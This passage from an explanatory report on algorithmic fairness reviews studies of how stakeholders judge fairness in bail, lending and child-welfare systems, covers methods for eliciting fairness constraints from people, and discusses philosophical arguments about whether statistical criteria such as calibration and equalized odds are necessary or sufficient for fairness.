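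$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,\text{short loan},F=1)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,\text{short loan},F=0)$$

This is the half of equalized odds that concerns false positives, restricted to one kind of loan. The limit on rejecting good borrowers, by contrast, does not compare groups. The lender from the earlier sections refuses 16 of the 80 people who would repay, so it would fail a limit of 10% even though it treats the two groups alike. Such a limit captures the complaint in the bail experiments about models that wronged many defendants of both races.

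The criterion about weights is harder to apply than it looks because a feature's weight depends on its units. In a simple credit model, the weight on savings becomes a thousand times larger if the bank records savings in thousands of euros instead of euros. Ranking the weights therefore means little unless the features are on a common scale. Many complex models also have no single weight for each feature.

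Participants averaged 89% on a test of their understanding afterwards, far better than the people Saha and colleagues tested on written rules. The participants had also received about an hour and a half of individual help, which a bank could hardly give every applicant. Most of their tolerances were between 0% and 20%, a wider range than in the first study.

Some of their requests conflict. One participant asked about gender and similar data, "Wouldn't it just be fair to just not collect it at all?" But if the bank did not collect it, nobody could check whether creditworthy women and men were approved at the same rate. Eight of the 18 participants wrote criteria about both inputs and outcomes, so someone may have to decide which demand comes first even within one person's list.

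### Three kinds of justice

Social psychologists, who have long studied why people accept some decisions and resent others, distinguish three kinds of justice. Distributive justice concerns who gets what, judged by a standard such as equality, need or equity (reward in proportion to contribution). Procedural justice concerns how decision-makers reach a decision, including whether the process is consistent, impartial and open. Interactional justice concerns how decision-makers treat the people affected, including whether they show respect and explain themselves properly.

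Fairness constraints mostly address distributive justice, and they cover only part of it. Demographic parity resembles equality between groups, and equal opportunity resembles equity because it looks at people who merit the loan. None of the six criteria in this report refers to need, unless the system predicts need. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) argue that formal measures are most likely to miss respectful treatment, adequate explanation and the right to contest a decision. Their framework is a proposal without data so far, but the random reversals that gave one lender equalized odds, described earlier, illustrate the problem. A creditworthy applicant who lost her loan that way would have an obvious complaint about the procedure, even if the error rates were equal.

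### Which information may a system use?

The choice of inputs is the easiest procedural concern to write down. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača et al., 2018) asked 576 Americans whether it was fair for COMPAS to use ten kinds of information in bail decisions. The figures below come from the 196 recruited through Mechanical Turk. The other 380, who resembled the national population more closely, ranked the inputs similarly but agreed less.

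| Information about the defendant | Called it fair to use |
|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% |
| Own criminal history | 94% |
| Substance abuse | 68% |
| Stability of work and housing | 62% |
| Personality | 46% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% |
| Social life and free time | 23% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% |

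A majority called each of the bottom five inputs unfair, although none records race or sex. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed eight properties that might explain these judgements. Two are about discrimination: whether the information results from belonging to a protected group, and whether using it harms such groups. The other six are whether the information is reliable, whether it is relevant, whether it is private, whether the person chose it, whether it causes the behaviour in question, and whether using it could start a vicious cycle. In a pilot survey, people cited relevance in 74% of their answers. The two properties about discrimination did not significantly help predict whether someone would call an input fair.

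A single statistical model predicted about 88% of the judgements from how each person had rated the eight properties. The researchers infer that people share much of their moral reasoning and disagree mainly about facts, such as whether a bad neighbourhood causes crime. If so, better evidence could settle many disputes over inputs. But people may also call an input irrelevant because using it feels wrong. Asking about fairness hardly changed the property ratings, which shows that the question did not distort them, but not which judgement came first. Political views may also affect the judgements. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) cites a finding that very liberal people consider using such information in bail decisions less fair than very conservative people do.

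A developer could turn the survey into a constraint by allowing only inputs that a majority calls fair. That would leave COMPAS with the top four. Dropping only those that a majority calls unfair would leave five, because neither side has a majority on personality. A majority for each input also doesn't guarantee a majority for the system. From the percentages alone, the share of people who accept all four could be anywhere from 19% to 62%.

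Such a rule controls the model's inputs but not what can be inferred from them. For example, unstable housing may carry much of the information about neighbourhood that people wanted to exclude. The rule also does not require anyone to check that a defendant's criminal record is correct or to give the defendant a chance to explain it.

### Reduced to a percentage

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked 19 people in a British city to think aloud about fictional automated decisions. In these cases, a computer refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, froze a bank account, or moved a passenger off an overbooked flight. The paper's title comes from one participant's objection that the system gave a man only his statistical chance of success and took no account of his actual abilities.

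Calibration within groups would make the percentage accurate, but the participant objected to being judged by a percentage. Some people in the study were happier with predictions based on a person's own behaviour, as when a lender refuses a loan to someone already in debt. A limit on inputs could partly satisfy them by excluding gender or age while keeping the repayment record. The model would still use other people's loans to work out what a repayment record predicts, however. Human loan officers do something similar when they rely on experience, so anyone who rejects all such inference would have to object to most lending, automated or not.

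Other participants complained that they could not negotiate, or that the computer lacked information about their circumstances. These complaints are partly measurable. Suppose the lender from the earlier sections lets refused applicants appeal. Its model wrongly refuses ten creditworthy people in group A and six in group B, and appeals reverse five of the ten refusals but only one of the six. The model's true positive rate is 80% for both groups, but after appeals the rates are 90% for group A and 83% for group B. A constraint could cover the final decisions if the lender recorded appeals and later repayments. Checking that constraint would show whether appeals worked equally well for both groups, but not whether anyone had listened to the applicants.

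Explanations also mattered to the 19 participants. They liked being told what an applicant could change, such as borrowing less, and thought a refusal less deserved when it rested on something beyond the applicant's control. But Binns and colleagues also showed 325 people online either one style of explanation or none, and the style made little difference to how just they thought the decisions were. Differences appeared only among 65 others who compared several styles for the same decision. They tended to rate explanations that cited a similar past customer as the least fair. Starke and colleagues' review reports similarly mixed results for transparency. An institution that requires explanations therefore can't assume that applicants will find its decisions fairer as a result.

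The researchers had meant to ask about interactional justice directly, but they dropped questions such as whether people had been able to express their views. Participants found these questions hard to interpret when the decision-maker was a computer and the case was fictional.

### What a constraint would need

Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, found that people can support a standard criterion and still object to imposing it. They interviewed eight social work students and four parents about a tool like the one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which scores reports to a child abuse hotline. Participants considered three criteria for each of five traits, including the child's age and the family's race. They supported equalized odds in 67% of their answers, demographic parity in 43%, and leaving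 the trait out of the model in 42%.

But participants understood the questions differently. Some answered whether equal rates would be enough to make the tool fair, some whether fairness required equal rates, and some whether the tool should be made to produce them. One student supported equalized odds for every trait but did not want accuracy lowered to achieve it. Another opposed it because she wanted to see where the tool was less accurate and find out why. Both could accept equalized odds as an audit test and reject it as a constraint, so the 67% overstates support for enforcing it.

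Individual fairness was also difficult to apply because people disagreed about which cases to treat alike. Cheng and colleagues showed 12 participants 14 pairs of cases and asked which child the tool should prioritise, if either. All 12 agreed on only one pair. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six prioritised the younger child and five treated the children equally, so any official measure of similarity would have to overrule about half of the participants.

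Sorted by what a constraint would need, the main concerns from these studies look like this:

| Concern | What a constraint would need |
|---|---|
| Equal error rates for groups that people name themselves | Existing data, if they record the group and the outcome |
| Some information should stay out of the model | A list of permitted inputs |
| Few good borrowers refused overall | Existing data on outcomes |
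| Similar cases treated alike | An agreed measure of similarity |
| Equal chances of correcting a mistake | Records of appeals and what happened afterwards |
| An agency's past conduct should count, as well as the family's | Data on its staff and interventions |
| Respect, and someone who listens | No constraint on the model can supply it |
| Judgement as an individual, without statistics | No constraint can supply it, because the model is statistical |
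| No predictive system | No constraint can express it |

*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes the concern about an agency's conduct. Predictive tools in child welfare often use records of earlier reports about a family. One participant, who had been in foster care and now ran a private agency, argued that six open cases meant the system had failed to help the family six times. She and others wanted data on which worker handled a case and what help the family received. Agencies already collect much of this information, so using it would require new modeling choices more than new technology.

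### Refusing the system

Stapleton and colleagues also asked whether agencies should use predictive models at all. They held seven workshops with 35 people, mostly parents who had been through the child welfare system and people who worked in it. Of the 32 who answered a survey question, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral.

Many of them thought that the agencies punished families instead of supporting them, and that prediction would bring more families under surveillance. After one mother called a domestic violence hotline for help, the agency investigated her and removed her child. She expected that parents already fighting the agency would have to "fight this computer system" as well. A student in the study by Cheng and colleagues wanted the tool to prioritise children of colour because they needed help. The two disagreed about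 what follows a high score. A group with few high scores may lose out if a high score brings help, but may be better off if it brings an investigation, and demographic parity would require equal rates of high scores in either case.

Participants who rejected the models offered alternatives, such as smaller caseloads, better training and giving the money directly to families. Ten people asked agencies to keep demographic data and postcodes out of any model they did use. Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge that this request conflicts with research that uses demographic data to reduce disparities.

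Supporters of predictive models reply that the alternatives are worse, since human judgement and paper checklists are also biased. Several participants agreed about the checklists, and caseworkers said colleagues manipulated the checklists to get the answers they wanted. A few participants thought that models could reduce individual workers' bias while slower reforms went ahead. Participants' views on the models did not always match their views on the agencies. Two child welfare professionals wanted to abolish the system but keep the tools, while one parent wanted to reform the system and abolish the models.

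The workshops cannot show how common refusal is among affected families. The researchers recruited many of the parents through an advocacy organisation and other participants through their own contacts, and they included few people who had been in foster care as children. But institutions should respond to refusal even if most families don't share that position. Refusal can also succeed, as it did in St. Paul, Minnesota, where parents and teachers blocked an algorithm intended to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system.

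An agency could answer part of the objection by comparing families' outcomes under the model with outcomes under smaller caseloads or direct payments of the same cost. Equal error rates would not show whether families would be better off without the model, because they only describe how it distributes its mistakes.

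## Can a constraint be built from stakeholders' judgements?

People who cannot define fairness can often recognise an unfair decision. Some researchers therefore ask stakeholders to judge particular cases, or to choose between models, and use an algorithm to infer the constraint from their answers. This method, called elicitation, is easier for people than writing their own criteria, and it can pick up expectations that match none of the standard criteria.

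### Judgements about pairs of people

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2021), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, show stakeholders pairs of people and ask how the system must treat them. Stakeholders can answer that it must treat the two alike, that it must treat the first at least as well as the second, that it must treat the second at least as well as the first, or that there is no constraint. Stakeholders compare people rather than say what each deserves, because Jung and colleagues regard fairness as relative. They cite the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said after a campus protest that the police had treated him unjustly but not unfairly, because they hit him without provocation but did the same to everyone else.

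Suppose a lender has records on three past applicants. Ana and Cara repaid their loans and Ben defaulted, so the most accurate model approves Ana and Cara and refuses Ben. A stakeholder who sees the three files, but not the outcomes, says that the lender should treat Ana and Ben alike and that Ben should do at least as well as Cara. If $p$ is an applicant's chance of approval, the answers become two constraints:

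$$p_{\text{Ana}}=p_{\text{Ben}},\qquad p_{\text{Ben}}\ge p_{\text{Cara}}$$

Under the first constraint alone, the lender could approve both Ana and Ben or refuse both, and would make one mistake either way. With the second constraint added, refusing Ana and Ben would mean refusing Cara too, for a total of two mistakes. The lender therefore approves all three and makes one mistake.

Obeying every judgement exactly can cost a lot of accuracy, so Jung and colleagues relax the constraints in two ways. The first is a tolerance $\gamma$ on each pair. With $\gamma=0.2$, the lender can approve Ana and Cara for certain and Ben with a probability of 80%, which lowers the expected number of mistakes to 0.8. The second is a budget $\eta$, which lets the model exceed the tolerance on some pairs if the average excess stays small. Training then minimises the error subject to

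$$p_i-p_j\le\gamma+\alpha_{ij},\qquad \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\le\eta$$

for every pair in which somebody thinks $j$ should do at least as well as $i$. Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the excess on that pair, $w_{ij}$ is the share of stakeholders who made the judgement, and $|A|$ is the number of comparisons put to them. Jung and colleagues solve the problem with a game like the one in the reductions method, with a price on each broken judgement.

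Stakeholders don't have to be consistent with themselves or each other. There is always a solution, because a model that gives everybody the same chance of approval satisfies every possible set of answers. This also means that a lender could satisfy the answers of the stakeholder in the example by refusing Ana, Ben and Cara, and only the need to predict accurately prevents that.

A lender can collect judgements on only a few pairs of people, so it needs to know whether the model will also satisfy judgements it didn't collect. Jung and colleagues prove that, with enough records and enough judged pairs, the average excess over $\gamma$ on the judged pairs will be close to the average for random pairs of new people from the same population. The number of records needed grows with the complexity of the model. However, the bound is too loose to help much in planning a study. For a linear model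 with eight inputs, their formula requires more than 200 million records to guarantee that the two averages differ by at most 0.2. Real models would probably do much better than this, but the theorem doesn't show how much better. It also limits only the average, so it guarantees nothing about a particular new applicant.

Jung and colleagues tried the method with 43 undergraduates, showing each 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal history and current charge, but not whether the defendant went on to reoffend. They had to say only whether the two should receive the same prediction. They said yes 1,432 times, about two thirds of the total.

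Respecting these answers reduced accuracy much more for some students than for others. Without constraints, the best model was wrong about 32% of the time. For some students, unfairness could be greatly reduced with only a slight increase in error. For others, the best available compromise was to mix the most accurate model with random guesses. Models were generally less accurate for students who constrained more pairs, but even among students who constrained about 16 pairs, the error varied by nearly eight percentage points at a tolerance of 0.3.

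Some conflict with accuracy was inevitable because 46% of the defendants reoffended. About half of all random pairs therefore contain one person who reoffended and one who did not, and a perfect predictor would have to give them different predictions. A student who thinks such a pair should receive the same prediction may be making a moral judgement, or may see nothing in the two files to tell the defendants apart. The answers do not show which reason a student had, although only the first is a reason to constrain a better-informed model.

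The students' judgements overlapped somewhat with a standard criterion, equal false positive rates. Models that followed these judgements more closely tended to have a smaller gap in false positive rates between black and white defendants, though the link was much weaker for other pairs of racial groups. Jung and colleagues measured all of this on the training data, so the experiment does not test how well the constraints carry over to new defendants. They also stress that the students were not stakeholders in COMPAS, and offer the study as a template for work with people who are, such as prison inmates.

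### Weights on errors and gaps

Judgements about pairs of people do not show how many extra mistakes a stakeholder would accept to narrow a gap between groups. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo, 2020) recovers this trade-off by asking a person to compare whole classifiers. The method assumes that the person already has a consistent way of scoring classifiers, even if he or she could not write it down.

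In a simple version, the person judges a model by its error plus a private weight $w$ times its gap in approval rates. The lender in the earlier sections had a model with an error of 20% and a gap of 12 points, and a modified model with an error of 20.6% and a gap of ten points. The modified model costs 0.6 points of error and saves two points of gap, so the person prefers it if

$$2w>0.6,\quad\text{that is, if } w>0.3$$

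One answer therefore shows whether the weight is above or below 0.3. The next question offers a pair of models with a different exchange rate, chosen to halve the remaining range. If $w$ is between 0 and 1, seven halvings locate it to within 0.01.

The full method has more weights to find. A person may mind false positives more than false negatives, and may care more about gaps in one kind of error or between some pairs of groups. Each unknown weight needs its own search. With two groups there are three unknowns, which takes 21 questions at seven questions each. With four groups there are six pairs and 13 unknowns, which takes 91 questions. More precision requires relatively few extra questions, since one more per weight halves the uncertainty.

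Hiranandani and colleagues tested the method on simulated answers. A real person would have to compare tables of error rates, and many of Saha and colleagues' participants misunderstood even a single criterion. In the simple search, a wrong first answer also rules out the half of the range that contains the true weight. Srivastava and colleagues' method allowed for such mistakes, but it had to choose among only four criteria.

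Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021), in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework*, begin from the philosophical idea of equality of opportunity. People's outcomes may differ because of what they deserve, but not because of circumstances that are morally irrelevant. Let $u$ be the benefit a person gets from a decision, $d$ what the person deserves and $c$ their circumstances. Fairness then requires the same distribution of benefits among equally deserving people, whatever their circumstances:

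$$F(u\mid c,d)=F(u\mid c',d)$$

Equalized odds is the special case in which what people deserve depends only on the true outcome, how much they benefit depends only on the prediction, and group membership is the irrelevant circumstance. To find out whether people accept these assumptions, Yaghini and colleagues asked 90 online workers 55 questions each about defendants based on the COMPAS data. Five questions were about which attributes may affect a decision, 25 were about which of two defendants deserved more leniency, and 25 were about which of two would benefit more from the prediction they received.

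The workers did not accept the assumptions behind equalized odds. When they judged what defendants deserved, the seriousness of the charge (average weight 0.46) counted about as much as whether the defendant would reoffend (0.41). A criterion built from their answers would therefore allow two defendants to receive different outcomes because one faced a more serious charge, even if neither would reoffend. That is close to how sentencing works, but it fits badly with bail, which is supposed to depend on what the defendant might do next. The questionnaire described sentencing decisions and mentioned both bail and jail time, so the workers may have been thinking about punishment.

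### When stakeholders disagree

Elicitation produces a separate constraint for each person, but the institution can usually run only one model. In the method of Jung and colleagues, the two relaxations combine people's answers in very different ways. If the budget $\eta$ is zero, the model must satisfy every judgement to within $\gamma$, even one made by a single stakeholder, so each person has a veto. If the budget is positive, violating a judgement uses more of it when more people share that judgement, so the process is more like a vote.

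Neither worked very well with the 43 students. When all 1,432 judgements were binding, the result was as bad as for the most demanding individual students. With a budget, the algorithm could match the accuracy of the unconstrained model while violating the average judgement by only about 25%. Jung and colleagues infer that roughly a quarter of the judgements caused all the difficulty. But judgements that an accurate model already satisfies do not change anyone's treatment, and dropping the difficult quarter may mean dropping the judgements in which the students disagreed with the model.

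WeBuildAI uses a more familiar kind of vote. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) developed it with the donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff of a service that delivers donated food. Each participant built a model of their own views on who should receive a donation, and each model then voted on its participant's behalf. WeBuildAI counts the votes by the Borda method, which gives an option more points the higher a model ranks it.

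Suppose five models rank three possible recipients, with two points for first place and one for second. Three models rank the shelter first, the pantry second and the school third. The other two rank the pantry first, the school second and the shelter third. The shelter gets six points, the pantry seven and the school two, so the pantry receives the food, even though three of the five models ranked the shelter first. The Borda method can therefore protect a minority from an option it strongly dislikes. Because the models vote on each donation separately, the participants never have to agree on a general criterion, but nobody can say in advance what the system guarantees to any group.

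In *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), participants had to reach agreement through discussion. EARN stands for "explain, ask, review, negotiate". The researchers recruited 18 people without AI expertise and explained eight fairness measures to each of them, using a credit model trained on German data. Each person ranked their three favourite measures and set tolerances. The researchers then formed three teams of six, separating people with similar preferences so that each team would have something to negotiate, and asked each team for a choice that all its members could approve. One person missed the team session.

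Seven of the 18 had put conditional statistical parity first. This measure requires equal approval rates among people who share a relevant feature, such as the same credit history. Six had chosen counterfactual fairness, and five had chosen consistency, under which an applicant receives the same prediction as the applicants most similar to them. Two people named a tie. Nobody put demographic parity first.

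The first team eliminated options by majority vote until it split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. It decided to use the first measure in general and the second whenever somebody complained. In the second team, everyone explained their choices, but nobody changed their mind. A vote failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result, so it adopted conditional statistical parity followed by both individual measures. The third team debated, with two members doing much of the talking, and chose counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

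Luo and colleagues conclude that people can reach consensus on measures without help from researchers. Each team did so in about an hour, which is encouraging, but the agreements leave much of the conflict unresolved. Suppose that among applicants with the same credit history, a model that ignores gender approves 50% of men and 40% of women. It satisfies counterfactual fairness, because switching the gender in a file doesn't change the decision. If the lender closes the gap with a lower threshold for women, some decisions will depend on gender, and the model will satisfy conditional statistical parity instead. The first and third teams ranked these two measures in opposite orders, so the teams might give the lender opposite instructions.

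The agreements also set no tolerances, and the members disagreed widely about them. In the second team, one person would have allowed no gap between groups and another a gap of 30%. A lender could not train a model until somebody chose a tolerance. Using a customary figure would not help much. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating AI Group Fairness*, point out that developers often apply a 20% margin to error rates, although the guidance it comes from concerns rates of favourable decisions. They propose writing the definition of fairness once in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, and using questionnaires to fill in the beliefs that vary between settings.

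Another way to combine preferences is to turn them into weights. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* defines eight measures, which compare either individuals or groups, either with or without matching people on a merit-related feature, and either among everybody or only among those who have the outcome. Each measure $R_m$ is a ratio that equals 1 when the treatment is equal. Stakeholders choose the weights $w_m$, and training minimises

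$$\text{prediction loss}-\lambda\sum_{m=1}^{8}w_m R_m$$

The framework's case study on COMPAS describes a hypothetical negotiation between public safety advocates, who want equal predictions for reoffenders with similar criminal records, and civil rights organisations, who want equal predictions on average for black and white defendants.

| Weights (public safety / civil rights) | Public safety measure | Civil rights measure | Accuracy |
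|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 0.76 | 0.89 | 92.6% |
| 50% / 50% | 0.70 | 0.92 | 95.7% |
| 10% / 90% | 0.68 | 0.94 | 96.3% |

Equal weights do not satisfy the two sides equally. If both insisted on the 80% rule that inspired the measures, the civil rights side would get what it wanted in every row and the public safety side in none. The formula penalizes unfairness at a fixed rate but sets no limit on it, so strictly speaking it does not impose a fairness constraint. Stakeholders who wanted a guaranteed minimum would have to search for weights that happened to produce one, or add the minimum as a separate condition.

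The accuracy figures are also hard to believe. The best model in the experiment with the 43 students was right about 68% of the time on data from the same source, so a model that was right 96% of the time probably had access to information that reveals the outcome. Nobody actually negotiated, since the framework's developers inferred each side's preferences from the literature and left studies with real users to future work.

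Curto and Comim (2023), in *SAF*, emphasize the process more than the formula. In their Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness, a development team first identifies everyone the system affects, including vulnerable groups, and agrees with them on what the system should achieve. Stakeholders then help define users' needs, join design sessions, give feedback on prototypes, and assess the system after its launch. The team repeats the process whenever it revises the model and publishes the compromises it has made. An agreement reached this way could cover matters that no constraint can express, such as how staff explain a refusal. But Curto and Comim do not say what should happen if stakeholders fail to agree, and they acknowledge that nobody had yet tested the process in practice.

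Only one of these methods came close to a working service:

| Method | How it handles disagreement | Where researchers tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise constraints | Tolerance and budget | With 43 students, on COMPAS data |
| Metric elicitation | Recovers one person's weights | With simulated answers |
| Equality-of-opportunity questions | Averages people's weights | With 90 online workers |
| WeBuildAI | Models vote on each donation | With the stakeholders of an operating food donation service |
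| EARN Fairness | Discussion until all approve | With 18 people, on a public credit dataset |
| Eight weighted measures | Negotiated weights | On public datasets, with assumed preferences |
| Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness | Agreement at each stage of development | Not tried when published |

The food donation service may have been an unusually favourable case. Its stakeholders formed a small community with a common purpose, and an organisation that receives no food today may receive some tomorrow. A defendant or a loan applicant usually gets one decision, from an institution whose interests may conflict with theirs.

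### What the answers depend on

Elicitation relies on people having a view of fairness that questions can reveal. Answers collected by Yaghini and colleagues cast some doubt on this. Asked directly, most workers said that race and gender should not affect a defendant's treatment. But when they compared defendants, they gave both attributes some weight on average, and were more lenient towards women (0.19) and non-white defendants (0.11). A constraint based on these comparisons would allow race to justify different outcomes, which one based on the direct answers would not.

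The workers may not have contradicted themselves. Some explained that biased policing gives certain groups longer criminal records, so taking race into account could correct for that bias. An average can also reflect the strong views of a minority. Liberals, who made up 65% of the sample, gave race a weight of 0.16, while conservatives gave it 0.01. The weights also depended on how the responses were combined. Yaghini and colleagues tried a statistical model designed to find common ground among participants, and it gave much more weight to previous convictions than the simple average did. They accept that they cannot rule out framing effects, and call for repeated studies with different wording.

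Whoever designs the questions also decides what people can ask for. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), Robertson and Salehi discuss systems that assign pupils to schools by families' preferences, and argue that satisfying individual preferences may hold back social justice when the resource is limited. A family can rank the schools on offer, but its ranking can't express that the city should have more good schools. Robertson and Salehi consider preferences a useful signal, but want people to have more expressive ways of taking part.

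Their objection applies to most of the methods in this section. A stakeholder who judges pairs of defendants can say that the court should treat two people alike, but not that it should release both. Participants in EARN Fairness could combine eight measures that experts had selected, but participants in the earlier, open-format credit study produced rules about inputs that none of the eight could express. Curto and Comim's process goes furthest towards meeting the objection, because its first stage allows stakeholders to conclude that the system should not exist. That option would have been useful to the parents in the child welfare workshops, though it is of little use unless the developer has promised in advance to accept the stakeholders' conclusion.

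Even well-designed questions can't capture the views of people who aren't asked. Only 9% of the workers in the sentencing study were African American and 4% were Hispanic, compared with 13% and 18% of the American population. The members of the three negotiating teams were all potential loan applicants, so no bank or regulator could object. A mixed group might have had more trouble agreeing, and its less powerful members might have found it harder to speak. Curto and Comim warn that developers may undervalue what vulnerable groups say, and that companies may use participation to make decisions they have already taken look legitimate. They recommend that stakeholders set objectives for their own participation, and that the developer publish these and assess them regularly. The company would still run the consultation, but outsiders could more easily notice if it was a sham.

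Even people who take part can lose their influence when the answers are combined. Suppose ten stakeholders consider Ana, Ben and Cara, and only one of them, who does the same seasonal work as Ben, knows that gaps in his employment record are normal. She says that Ben should do at least as well as Cara, and the other nine see no need for a constraint. Her judgement has a weight of 0.1, so breaking it uses a tenth of the budget that breaking a unanimous judgement would. The model will break hers first, although she is the only one who understands Ben's record. The first negotiating team did something similar when it dropped the measures that few members had chosen.

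Jung and colleagues anticipate the worry that stakeholders may be biased and pass their bias on to the model. They regard fairness as subjective and would address bias by choosing whom to ask and how. This seems too lax for decisions about bail or credit, where a panel could sincerely agree to treat a minority badly. Yaghini and colleagues are stricter, saying that a simple majority should not determine the rights and freedoms of a minority. They suggest giving more weight to people with more at stake or a history of exclusion, and overruling opinions that violate basic rights or rest on harmful stereotypes.

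Any such safeguard reintroduces a standard that the participants did not choose. Curto and Comim, for example, require every agreement to satisfy at least demographic parity. Under that rule, the negotiating teams would have had to accept a criterion that none of their members had ranked first.

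## Does satisfying a criterion make the decisions fair?

Suppose stakeholders agree on a criterion, a lender's model satisfies it, and the lender tells applicants that its decisions are fair. That conclusion follows only if the criterion is sufficient for fairness, meaning that every system that satisfies it is fair. People who call a system unfair because it fails a criterion assume instead that the criterion is necessary, meaning that every fair system satisfies it. Philosophers have found counterexamples to both assumptions, and they disagree about what the criteria are still useful for.

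### Coins in two rooms

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) describes a predictor that seems perfectly fair and checks which criteria it violates. Each person randomly receives a biased coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random to room A or room B. The predictor uses the coin's label as the person's score and predicts that the coin will land heads if the score is above 0.5.

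In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
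| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads predictions that are right | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Nobody in either room seems to have a complaint. The predictor ignores the room and uses only the relevant fact, and no other method could be expected to do as well. Yet of the eleven criteria Hedden collected from the literature, it satisfies only calibration within groups and violates the rest, including demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity.

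The impossibility theorems apply only when base rates differ, so they don't explain the gaps here, where half the people in each room get heads. The gaps arise because most labels in room A are far from 0.5, which makes the coins easy to predict, while every label in room B is close to 0.5. This is the problem of infra-marginality again, which can occur even when base rates are equal.

Hedden concludes that none of the other ten criteria is necessary for fairness. One counterexample is enough to show this, even if it is unrealistic. He limits the claim to predictions, not the decisions people base on them, and to unfairness that people suffer because of their group. He also accepts that rooms are unlike races or sexes, since the people in room A have no history of being oppressed and being there doesn't affect how a coin lands. Real groups with equal base rates probably have similar spreads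 of risk too, so they would seldom produce gaps like those in the table.

### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that a coin's label is morally different from the scores that real systems produce. The label describes that coin alone, and anyone could check it by flipping the coin many times. Nobody can measure a defendant's risk through repeated trials, so the developers of COMPAS had to estimate it from the behaviour of other defendants. Viganò and colleagues think there is a moral reason not to judge people this way, since it treats a person as a specimen of a category, but that other reasons can outweigh this one. They compare a car insurer that sets a woman's premium from her own driving record with one that uses the accidents of people like her. Some of the people Binns and colleagues interviewed drew the same distinction.

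If using other people's data needs a justification, part of it might be that the harm from mistakes falls proportionately on different groups. Equalized odds might be what makes the harm proportionate. The coin example therefore doesn't show that equalized odds is unnecessary for systems like COMPAS.

Fleisher replies in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* with a modified coin example, in which all the coins from one factory run have the same bias and each label records how earlier coins from that run landed. The predictions now rest on data about other coins, and they still seem fair. Hedden's paper contains a version with real people. It starts with any well-calibrated algorithm, such as one that predicts loan defaults from applicants' files, and assigns the applicants to two rooms at random. The error rates in the rooms may differ, but the algorithm isn't unfair to anyone because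 of their room.

These replies refute the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates. Viganò and colleagues could still be right about particular systems, but they only assume for the sake of argument that fairness requires proportionate harm, and they don't show that equalized odds would make harm proportionate.

Hedden's example of random rooms is also less informative about large groups. Chance can easily produce big gaps between rooms of 20 people, but it almost never would between rooms of 20,000, because the two rooms would contain nearly the same mix of people. A large gap between large groups is therefore a sign that something other than chance contributed to it, and the example gives us no reason to ignore it.

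### Is calibration different?

Hedden makes a possible exception for calibration because, without it, the same score would be different evidence about members of different groups. Fleisher thinks that even calibration is unnecessary. He imagines a city deciding which houses to treat for lead paint, which is more common in the homes of black residents. Overlooking a house could poison a child and treatment is cheap, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. A score of 10 then implies a higher chance of lead in a black family's house than in a white family's, which violates calibration, but every house is treated and nobody is wronged. Hedden could answer that a score that never varies is a decision, not a prediction. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, gives the more ordinary example of employers hiring without algorithms, where we do not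 think that a lack of calibration makes the process unfairly biased.

Calibration isn't sufficient for fairness either. Fleisher gives the example of a bank that scores applicants only by postcode, as American lenders once did to avoid lending in black neighbourhoods. Suppose that 90% of applicants in one postcode and 60% in another would repay, whatever their race, and that most black applicants live in the second. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 are then calibrated for both black and white applicants. If the bank lends only to people who score above 0.8, it refuses everyone in the second postcode, including the 60% who would repay. The bank didn't check their incomes and payment records, which might have identified them. Even if the bank had chosen to use postcodes to exclude black applicants, a calibration test would not reveal this.

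Fairness gerrymandering is possible with calibration too. Suppose 50 men and 50 women in each of two groups have a score of 0.6:

| Would repay, out of 50 people with a score of 0.6 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 25 | 35 |
| Group B | 35 | 25 |

The score is exactly right for group A, group B, men and women, because 60 of every 100 people in each group repay. But it is too high for women in group B, only half of whom repay, and too low for women in group A.

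Calibration is often easy to achieve, which further limits its value as evidence of fairness. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that in many settings ordinary training produces calibration within groups without any fairness constraint. They also prove that the closer a learned score comes to the best possible one, the more strongly it violates equalized odds and demographic parity. An institution that cites calibration as proof of fairness may therefore have shown only that it trained its model competently.

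### Criteria as warning signs

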